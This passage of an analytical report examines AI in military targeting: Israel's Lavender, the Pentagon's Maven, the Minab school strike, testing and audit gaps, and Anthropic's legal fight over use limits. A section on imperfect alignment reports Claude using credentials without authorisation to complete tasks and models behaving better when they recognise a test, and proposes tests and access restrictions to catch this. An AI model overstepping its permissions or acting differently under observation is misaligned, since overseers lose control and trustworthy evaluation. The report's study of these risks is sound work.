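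The military also says that Lavender is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". Space War questioned this distinction because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, which would make a database of suspected members a list of potential targets. In Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan defend the military by calling the tools only "a very preliminary" part of targeting. A preliminary step can still matter a great deal if reviewers rarely overturn it. Human Rights Watch (2024) later concluded that four of the Israeli military's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

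The 10 per cent figure must refer to the people Lavender marked, not everyone it scored. A tenth of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million inhabitants is 220,000. Even if all 37,000 names on the list were wrong and Lavender had missed all of the territory's militants, who numbered in the tens of thousands, it would have made fewer mistakes than that. If one name in ten was wrong when the list was longest, about 3,700 people were wrongly included. The number who were not lawful targets could be higher, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government and the software might correctly link a clerk to Hamas even though he was not a fighter. Checking that a target was male would catch either kind of mistake only if the person was a woman.

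### What the software did and what commanders decided

Commanders, not Lavender, set the number of civilians an officer could put at risk, chose unguided bombs and decided to strike family homes. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, a much looser limit than in earlier wars. The order would also have applied to targets that analysts found without AI.

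A hypothetical example shows how much the rules for strikes can matter. Suppose an army strikes 1,000 homes, a tenth of the intended targets are misidentified, and each strike kills the target and four bystanders. The strikes kill 100 misidentified people and 4,000 bystanders. Perfect software would prevent the 100 mistaken strikes and save 500 of these 4,100 people, or 12 per cent. If commanders instead waited until each target had left home, and this cut bystander deaths to one per strike, 3,000 people would be saved, or 73 per cent, with no improvement in the software.

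But the software also affects how much harm a permissive rule can do. If analysts alone could find only 100 targets, 400 bystanders would die under the same rule instead of 4,000. "Where's Daddy?" is even harder to separate from the rules, because commanders who wanted to hit people at home needed a quick way to learn when they were there. Software and rules multiply each other's effects, so an investigation that blamed only one would miss part of the cause.

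### How the Maven Smart System works

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data analytics company, became the main contractor. The Maven Smart System is now the Pentagon's main AI-enabled software for targeting. Based on CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and a study of Army exercises, Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a strike typically goes through these steps:

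1. The system gathers satellite images, drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and documents on one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models find possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one. Analysts confirm or reject the labels.
3. A user picks a target. The software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it by measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
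4. The request goes to the chain of command for approval.
5. A user sends the order, watches the strike through the same sensors and stores an assessment of the damage.

The Pentagon's chief AI officer said staff used to do this work with eight or nine separate systems. Language models now let them ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns in thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. An anonymous official at the agency that handles satellite imagery told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS reports both figures without any test to support them.

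CSIS also writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but cites no error rates. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have probably improved since then, but at 60 per cent accuracy, analysts would have to correct two labels in every five, which would use up much of the time the software saves.

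### Twenty people in place of two thousand

Emelia Probasco of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is the best-known claim about Maven's productivity, and it comes from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the system in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised finding targets, discarding unlawful ones and assigning the rest to weapons, first in simulations and later with live fire at practice targets.

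Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise to learn how the Army had built the system. They deliberately left out the details of its use because it was still in service. The paper therefore doesn't explain how anyone measured the two cells' performance, and it gives no count of wrong targets. An exercise is also easier than a real operation in one respect, because its organisers know what every practice target is and nobody lives there. The claim is good evidence that a small staff can move many requests through the process, but little evidence of whether that staff would notice that a barracks had become a school.

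Army leaders hoped to go further, to 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If all 20 people worked only on these decisions, with one person per decision, they would have 72 seconds for each.

The exercises also provide evidence that learning quickly helps. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and developers improved it. The corps worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback, so its speed came partly from frequent tests.

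### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites Pentagon data showing a total of 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day.

AI's contribution to this pace is uncertain. CSIS calls the first day's total ten times what was possible before Maven, which implies a limit of about 100 targets a day. Kane and Chaudhry write that the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 Iraq invasion. If it was only slightly more than double, American forces came close to 500 targets a day in 2003 without Maven. The two comparisons may count different things, such as targets planners prepared in advance and targets they found during the fighting.

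Attacking a thousand targets in 24 hours means striking one every 86 seconds on average, but that rate doesn't measure how long planners reviewed each target. They can study a fixed site for months before a war, but may have spent almost no time on some sites added in the last few days before it began.

Anthropic's Claude was the language model inside Maven when the war began, although the Pentagon was already disputing contract terms with the company. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" the first day's targets. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets. It is unclear from these accounts whether Claude found new sites in raw intelligence or sorted an existing list. Sorting an old list preserves its mistakes, while searching raw intelligence could add new ones or turn up evidence against old entries.

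American officials say that people approved the strikes. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said humans kept final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Nobody has published evidence that contradicts him. His statement does not cover how long the approving officers had for each target or what they could see besides Maven's display.

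The pace did not bring a quick victory. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that nearly nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and few oil tankers were passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Destroying many targets was not enough to win, though a slower campaign might have gone even worse.

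### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of its compound.

Counts of the dead vary. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* gives a toll of 175, a figure from Iran's ambassador to the United Nations. In April, Minab's prosecutor gave a lower final toll of 156, which DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, breaks down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Drop Site News reporters who spoke to witnesses also counted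 at least 156 dead, 120 of them children, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The conflict research group Airwars recorded names and ages and put the number of schoolchildren killed above 100, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike that killed*. The later counts agree closely, though some may rely on the prosecutor's. The United States has not published a count.

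Trump at first blamed Iran. Within two weeks, a preliminary American military inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to The New York Times (2026). Central Command's officers had created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which still listed the school as a military site.

NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that analysts recorded in 2019 that the site had been modified, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. It adds that targeting staff relied on seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. This is odd, because a commercial image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The military's image may have been older than reported or less sharp, or nobody may have looked at it closely.

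CNN reported in July that the platform the US military uses to develop targets had displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this is right, commanders overrode a software check that was working.

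The evidence that AI contributed is thinner. Just Security noted that in March, officials considered it unlikely that an AI-assisted targeting system had caused the error. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also found that Claude had apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target. Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had found that over-reliance on AI contributed, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery. Its investigation relied on more than two dozen current and former officials, all anonymous. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, the full report had been nearly complete for months by October, but officials planned to withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. It is not known to have been released since.

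There is some evidence that AI played a part, but no public evidence that an AI system mistook the school for a base. "Over-reliance" could mean that software moved the old entry up the list and staff assumed someone had checked it. It could also mean that officers expected the software to notice the playground, or only that AI allowed so many targets that nobody had time to recheck this one. Maven's logs could help distinguish these possibilities, since they should record who opened the file, when and for how long.

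The most direct explanation for the error is old data, which has caused the same error without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because their databases did not show that it had moved there three years before. But old data alone do not explain why nobody caught the mistake. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming assault, given in the last days of February, left less time to finalise targets. They also cited cuts to the teams that protect civilians. Haste and thin review probably allowed a bad database entry to lead to a strike. Planners might still have attacked the compound without AI, since it had been on the list for years and was next to a real base. But with a shorter list, someone might have had time to read the warnings.

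### What the law requires an attacker to find out

The law of war imposes three main duties on an attacker, which Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out in detail. Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but both accept the basic duties as binding custom.

Distinction means attacking only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. A building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Soldiers firing from a school can make it a military objective, while a former barracks no longer qualifies once it is used only as a school. The attacker therefore needs to know how people use the building now, which an old photograph or a map showing who owns it may not show.

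Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. This requires estimating who will be inside the building, how much damage the weapon will do to it, and how much military value the target has at the time. No formula converts lives into military advantage, so a person has to weigh them, and a standing limit of 20 civilians cannot do this by itself. A commander may reasonably accept some risk to civilians to stop a rocket team that is about to fire, but the same risk could be excessive for a junior militant asleep at home. The Israeli military says its procedures require a separate assessment for every strike, but this is hard to do in 20 seconds unless someone else has already done most of the assessment.

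Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if they learn that the target is civilian. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence at Minab showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. What is feasible depends on the circumstances. A crew with 36 seconds to stop a missile can check very little, but the compound at Minab was a fixed site that had been there for years, and the United States chose the day the war began. If planners had checked a recent image, they could have removed the school from the target list. Even if they had still thought it was a barracks, the classrooms would have been empty if they had struck at night.

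Speed can help an army meet these duties as well as undermine them. A faster communications link can let an officer learn that children have entered a building in time to stop the attack. Automation can also shorten the search for information and leave more time to weigh it. The legal danger arises when an army sets a pace too fast for its staff to do the checks that circumstances would otherwise allow, and then treats those checks as infeasible.

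### The case that AI can save civilians

The Israeli military argues that Gospel and Lavender make analysts better informed and reduce errors. Probasco similarly found that staff without Maven had to work manually, which created many opportunities for mistakes. Better software could plausibly have prevented what happened at Minab. A program that searched every database for the site's coordinates might have found the 2019 note, and the automatic map check that some targeting experts hope for might have flagged a school.

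Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and only 3 per cent analysing them, or 18 minutes of a ten-hour shift. If software did all the collecting, an analyst could spend the whole shift reviewing a single difficult target more thoroughly, or review 33 targets for 18 minutes each, no more thoroughly than before. According to Feldstein, armed forces are using the systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

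Software could protect civilians even if its judgements were no better than people's, because it can display schools, hospitals and recent movements beside the target. But the sources for this argument mostly describe what the tools could do. Neither the Israeli nor the American military has published civilian deaths per strike with and without the software, or the number of planned attacks cancelled because of it. Such cancellations may be common, but they would seldom become public.

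Commanders had already bypassed the warnings about old intelligence that CNN described, so they might also have bypassed an alert from a new program that flagged the school. An alert protects people only if it stops the strike until someone resolves it, and commanders would need to accept that delay.

### No comparison group

If civilian deaths per strike rose or fell in Gaza or Iran, an outsider could not tell how much of the change came from AI. The Gaza campaign differed from Israel's earlier wars in its aims, rules and scale as well as its software. The 2026 Iran campaign differed from the 2003 invasion of Iraq in all of these, and also in the weapons, the enemy and the cuts to civilian protection. No army has run the ideal study during a war, which would randomly assign similar targets to staffs with and without AI, give both the same rules, and count the mistakes.

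The errors that become public are also a poor sample of all errors. Reporters and investigators spent months on Minab because the strike killed more than a hundred children beside a base that anyone could find on a satellite image. A strike that killed one innocent driver on a rural road might never be reported. One known disaster among the first 1,000 targets therefore does not establish the error rate or an upper limit on it.

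The people who talk are not typical either. An officer troubled by what he did has more reason to call a journalist than one who saw careful work. A military protecting its reputation publishes its procedures but not its refusal rates. Officials who brief reporters about Minab may also want to blame a machine, a rival agency or the commanders who overruled them.

Armed forces already hold much of the missing evidence. They could give cleared outside investigators a random sample of proposed targets, including those that officers refused, with the age of the intelligence and the time each reviewer spent. Investigators could then re-examine every target in the sample using later images and witness reports, which would give the first public estimate of how often the people approving these strikes were wrong. They could also compare files read for 20 seconds with files read for 15 minutes, though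 the comparison would be imperfect because officers probably spend longer on hard cases.

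## Audits, testing and the reliability of fielded models

Neither Israel nor the United States has published how often its targeting software is wrong. Officials may know the error rates, but only if someone has the staff, time and access to measure them. In the Pentagon, weapon testers mainly do that work, partly shared in the case of AI with a small office that auditors examined in 2026.

### How testers judge a conventional weapon

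A new missile goes through several kinds of tests. In developmental testing, engineers check whether the design meets its specification, such as whether the motor burns long enough. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the missile in realistic conditions against people playing the enemy. Live-fire testing measures the damage a weapon does and, for a vehicle or aircraft, how well its crew survives a hit.

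Missiles are expensive, so testers fire only a few. If 20 shots out of 20 hit, the true hit rate could still be as low as 86 per cent, since missiles with that rate would hit 20 times in a row in about 5 per cent of such tests. Physics helps testers generalise from so few shots. A missile that flies well at 10 kilometres and at 20 will almost certainly fly well at 15, and the factory builds later missiles to the same design as the ones tested.

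### Why a general-purpose model is harder to certify

Testers cannot reliably infer how a language model will answer one question from its answers to similar ones. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a prompt changed a model's military advice. The supplier may also replace the model within weeks. Kane and Chaudhry argue that constant change makes the old approach of "test now, deploy forever" obsolete.

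The 30-day deadline for new models shows how quickly test results go stale. Suppose a supplier releases a new version every R days, the Pentagon fields each version 30 days after release, and a full test takes T days from release. If T is at least 30, then

share of a version's service with test results = (R + 30 − T) ÷ R, or zero if this is negative.

If a new version is released every 56 days and testing takes 42 days, the staff has test results for 79 per cent of the time it uses each version. If testing takes 90 days, the results arrive four days after the next version has replaced the tested one. Testers can run automated question sets in days, but may need months to arrange an exercise with real troops.

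Adding suppliers increases the testing load. Kane and Chaudhry say that the Pentagon went from one frontier AI supplier on its most highly classified networks to eight on 1 May 2026, without expanding its evaluation capacity to match. If each of the eight released a new version every 56 days, testers would receive one a week on average.

A better average can also hide new faults. Say an old model gets 950 of 1,000 test cases right and its replacement gets 970. The replacement might have fixed 40 of the old model's 50 errors and introduced 20 of its own. Staff who had learned to double-check the old model's weak spots would be looking in the wrong places for those 20. Testers can find them by running every version through the same set of cases, as long as the supplier can't see the cases and train on them.

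Reliability also varies greatly by task. Kane and Chaudhry cite the HalluLens benchmark, on which frontier models invented answers to roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions, and to as many as 94 per cent of questions about things that do not exist. HalluLens dates from 2025 and tests what models can answer without looking anything up, so newer models connected to a database should do much better. The spread is more useful than the rates themselves, because a single accuracy figure for a general-purpose model is a poor guide to how it will perform on the particular job an officer gives it.

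### The audit of October 2026

On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published its review of "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. The Chief Digital and AI Officer writes the guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies carry it out.

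In February 2026, the office's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised positions (Military Times, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). The division does not review each of the 378 uses itself, but it provides the tools and expertise that project teams say they lack. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring.

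A 2022 plan set 64 tasks for putting the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI into practice, and 29 were still incomplete in April 2026. The working council where the services share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI, a reasonable priority for such an understaffed office. Four parts of the department told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that during the gap they had problems that more collaboration could have eased.

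GAO also surveyed one project team from each of ten services and agencies, with projects that included automatic target recognition. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the Responsible AI tenets, and six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. But four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after fielding, KJZZ reports. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so those three teams may learn this later. The blog Bot Mutiny, in *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), identifies two practical obstacles from the responses: the Marine Corps had no Responsible AI tools on classified networks, and the Air Force could not inspect its suppliers' proprietary models.

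The ten projects GAO chose cannot represent all 378. GAO also examined how the department manages AI, not how often the systems make mistakes. Software from a badly managed project can still be accurate, and complete paperwork does not guarantee that software works. The audit is good evidence that the Pentagon has little central capacity to find out which of its AI systems work.

GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter setting out its duties and how often it meets, and that it deal with the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* adds that GAO asked Congress to consider enforcing two older recommendations, one on who does what in AI projects and the other on identifying the department's AI workforce.

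In August 2025, the Pentagon moved its AI office from the deputy secretary to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also runs the Barrier Removal Board. A defence official told MeriTalk, in *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*, that the change would create "a powerful innovation engine" without extra layers of review. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the AI office, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it lets the office move faster. Both may be right, but if the Responsible AI Division thinks a model needs another month of tests, it must now persuade a superior who is also responsible for removing delays.

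### Cuts to the weapon-testing office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The office oversees the services' tests and tells Congress whether major weapons work.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian staff from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days. He wanted to remove functions that were redundant or not required by law. In his memorandum, he projected savings of $300 million a year and said the changes would "improve the lethality, readiness, and efficiency of our Armed Forces", according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. By September 2025 the office had grown back to 45 positions.

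The number of weapon programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some had finished testing, and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, so staff cuts do not explain the whole drop. The office's positions fell from 126 to 45, which raised the average load from about two programmes per position to nearly four. Staff told GAO that they were covering kinds of weapon they had no expertise in. Losing the contractors also disrupted access to test data for about two months, according to GAO.

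The office closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which would probably have handled questions about AI. But it protected some other work and built up new units for cyber and space.

Staff at the testing office worry most about programmes in the "middle tier of acquisition", a route for buying weapons quickly. The office oversees only 15 of about 110 such programmes, and its staff fear that the services could use this route to avoid tests the law would otherwise require. GAO concluded that cuts to the office raise the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". It did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a hidden fault because of the cuts, which is somewhat reassuring, but a smaller office would also find fewer such cases.

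The Pentagon's testing problems are much older than Hegseth's cuts. GAO's Shelby Oakley said in *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) that they had lasted through many administrations over 35 years. In December 2025 her team found that official policy mostly left out four practices that leading companies use to develop products quickly: involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds, using detailed digital models of the product, and asking users for feedback throughout. GAO made 13 recommendations and stood by all of them, though the department accepted only seven fully and five in part. A reformer who wanted speed could start with these recommendations, since faults found during design are much quicker to fix than faults found in a finished weapon.

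Legal review and civilian protection have also lost staff. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he wanted lawyers who gave sound advice and were not roadblocks. A lawyer who has seen a superior dismissed for getting in the way has a reason to approve a doubtful weapon, though the new top lawyers may be just as rigorous. Officials later cited cuts to civilian-protection teams in explaining the Minab strike. In May 2026 GAO found that the Pentagon had no plan to review the effects of its wider cuts to civilian staff, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*.

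### Checks that Congress and the Pentagon have added

Congress has pushed back against cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office. Section 904 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. In August 2026, lawmakers wrote to the secretary, Pete Hegseth, arguing that he was not meeting this requirement. Their letter (Senator Warren's office, 2026) also complains that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. By May, the office had missed a separate deadline to tell Congress how the cuts had affected its work.

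The 2026 act also requires a team from across the department to write, by June 2027, a common framework for assessing AI models. If the services keep to the 30-day schedule, they will have fielded several generations of models by then.

Congress relies heavily on what the Pentagon reports to it, and AI now drafts some of those reports. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, said AI could cut the staff time for a report from 200 hours to five, according to Fortune (2026). If officials spent some of the saved time checking facts, Congress could get better reports.

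NSPM-11 also ordered standard methods for testing AI, but Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum neither names an office responsible for assurance nor funds it. Standard methods would still be valuable if they let one service reuse another's test results, because eight suppliers' models are too many for every service to test alone.

The Pentagon's software rule of September 2026 requires human approval of AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and it makes developers put AI-written code through the same kinds of review and security testing as code that people write. It also tells each part of the department to set requirements for every AI-enabled capability, verify its performance before deployment and monitor it in operation, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. If the services comply, this monitoring will cover the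 three teams that did not know about it.

Human approval works best for code, which a programmer can read line by line. When a supplier replaces a language model, the change is in billions of numbers that nobody can read, so a reviewer can base approval only on test results. For models, the rule's duty to verify and monitor performance therefore matters more than its requirement for human approval.

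### What "imperfect alignment" looks like in practice

AI developers have described one kind of imperfection, though Hegseth did not say which kinds he was prepared to accept. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported that the model sometimes went too far in trying to finish coding and office tasks. In a few cases during internal use, the model had used login credentials without authorisation to complete ordinary requests.

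Anthropic had no commercial reason to invent these incidents, so the report is credible. But it describes only a few incidents and gives no rate, so it can't be used to calculate how often a military agent would do the same. A military version might have different training and instructions, and a closed network offers fewer ways to go wrong, though it may also give the agent access to more dangerous things. An office agent that uses a colleague's access might read a private file, while one in a military headquarters might send an order that its user only wanted drafted.

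These reports show that a model can follow instructions well most of the time and still ignore a limit that blocks its task, though they do not show that AI in military service is exceeding its orders. A test that only checks whether the agent completed its assignment would score such a case as a success. Testers need to set tasks that the agent cannot finish within its permissions and see whether it stops and asks. They should also make the tasks look like everyday work, because developers have found that models sometimes recognise a test, and may behave better in it than elsewhere.

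Commanders can reduce the danger without waiting for better models. If an AI agent's account can't send orders, and the headquarters keeps other people's credentials away from the agent, an alignment failure is much less likely to lead to a strike. This slows operations somewhat, since a person must then send each order.

### When fielding is a good test

In November 2025, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". This is sensible when the risk is financial. A department that buys ten cheap prototypes, expecting seven to fail, may get three good weapons to its troops years earlier. But a hidden fault in a fielded weapon is already an operational risk, borne by the troops or nearby civilians.

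Users do find faults that testers miss, but how much harm they do while learning depends mainly on whether anyone notices the errors. Let d be the chance that someone recognises an error and reports it, and H the harm each error does. On average there will be 1/d errors up to and including the first one reported, so

expected harm before the fault comes to light = H ÷ d.

If planners notice half of the map references an assistant invents, they will report the fault after two on average, having lost a few minutes. If an army learns of only one wrong strike in fifty, it will make an average of 50 before the first report. The fast headquarters from the earlier example, with four wrong strikes a day, reaches that number in under two weeks, while the slow one, with one every ten days, takes well over a year. Heavier use does find faults sooner, as advocates say, but the same number of people are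 harmed before the first report, and one report may not be enough to reveal a pattern.

An army can raise d, the chance that a wrong strike is reported, by looking for its mistakes. If investigators re-examined a random half of all strikes and recognised every error in that half, the average number of wrong strikes before the first report would fall from 50 to about two. Fast fielding relies partly on feedback from staff who investigate civilian harm, so a department that cuts them learns more slowly from every system it fields.

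The lesson also has to reach the people who can use it, which was the job of the council that stopped meeting. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a GAO study of 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon, urged agencies to collect and apply the lessons from those purchases. The Pentagon missed its own July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its leading AI projects, according to Kane and Chaudhry, and by August had said nothing about the projects' status. Outsiders cannot tell whether the projects were slow or had revealed problems worth knowing about.

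Even a perfect reporting system is no help with some errors. If early-warning software reported an attack that was not happening and a government retaliated, the harm would be so great that even one such error would be unacceptable. Other faults never show up in peacetime because an enemy saves its best decoys and jamming for a war, so a targeting system could work for years in exercises and fail in the first week of fighting.

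The Pentagon could learn from real use with much less danger by running a new model silently beside the old one. The new model would receive the same live data, but its proposals would go to testers, not commanders. The testers could compare the two models' proposals daily and investigate every disagreement. This works well for choosing between two versions, and with a large staff it could begin the day a model arrived. It would miss errors that both models share, such as treating a school as a barracks because an old database still lists it as one.

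## The dispute over suppliers' limits on military use

The company that makes a model also tests it, and may conclude that the model is unfit for some uses. Anthropic concluded this about two uses of its model Claude. In 2026 its refusal to permit them led to a government-wide ban, two lawsuits and opposite results in two courts.

### The contract and the two exceptions

The fullest public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War used a special version, Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms.

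Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than those for commercial customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The department did not treat these limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

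That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged arguments and draft clauses by email from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026.

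### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

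Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not a company, makes military decisions, but said some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that depended on it up to six months. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and barred all military contractors from doing any business with it. On 3 March he signed formal designations under two procurement laws. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here," about the latest draft contract, which the two sides never signed.

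### Two laws and two results

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March, one case for each law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* tracks the Washington case.

| Date (2026) | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Suspends the ban and the first designation |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) | Refuses to suspend the second designation during "an active military conflict" |
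| 27 August | District court, California | Rules for Anthropic on most claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the second designation, 2–1 |

In California, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and the Fifth by giving the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it could do neither, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin also said that the department was free to choose a different supplier.

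The D.C. Circuit applied a broader law. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the California case turned on the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, whereas the law before the D.C. Circuit covers manipulation by "any person". The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. It also concluded that Hegseth had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought that this law required malicious intent too, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

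The majority relied on two incidents that look weaker in Lin's account. In the first, Claude refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They were using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the second, according to the majority, Anthropic had asserted that a possible military operation would break its terms. Lin found only that an unnamed executive had questioned a use of Claude, for reasons not in the record, and that Amodei had then told the department he did not object. The D.C. Circuit was asking whether Hegseth's worry was reasonable, which is much easier to show than that he was right.

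Lin ruled on how the government may treat a critic, and the D.C. Circuit ruled on whether a supplier's restrictions can count as a risk, but neither court decided who should set the limits on military AI.

### Where the dispute stood in late November 2026

The California injunction still blocked the first designation and the wider ban. The second designation remained in force, so the department could keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove the products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

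On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. No decision had been reported by the end of November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

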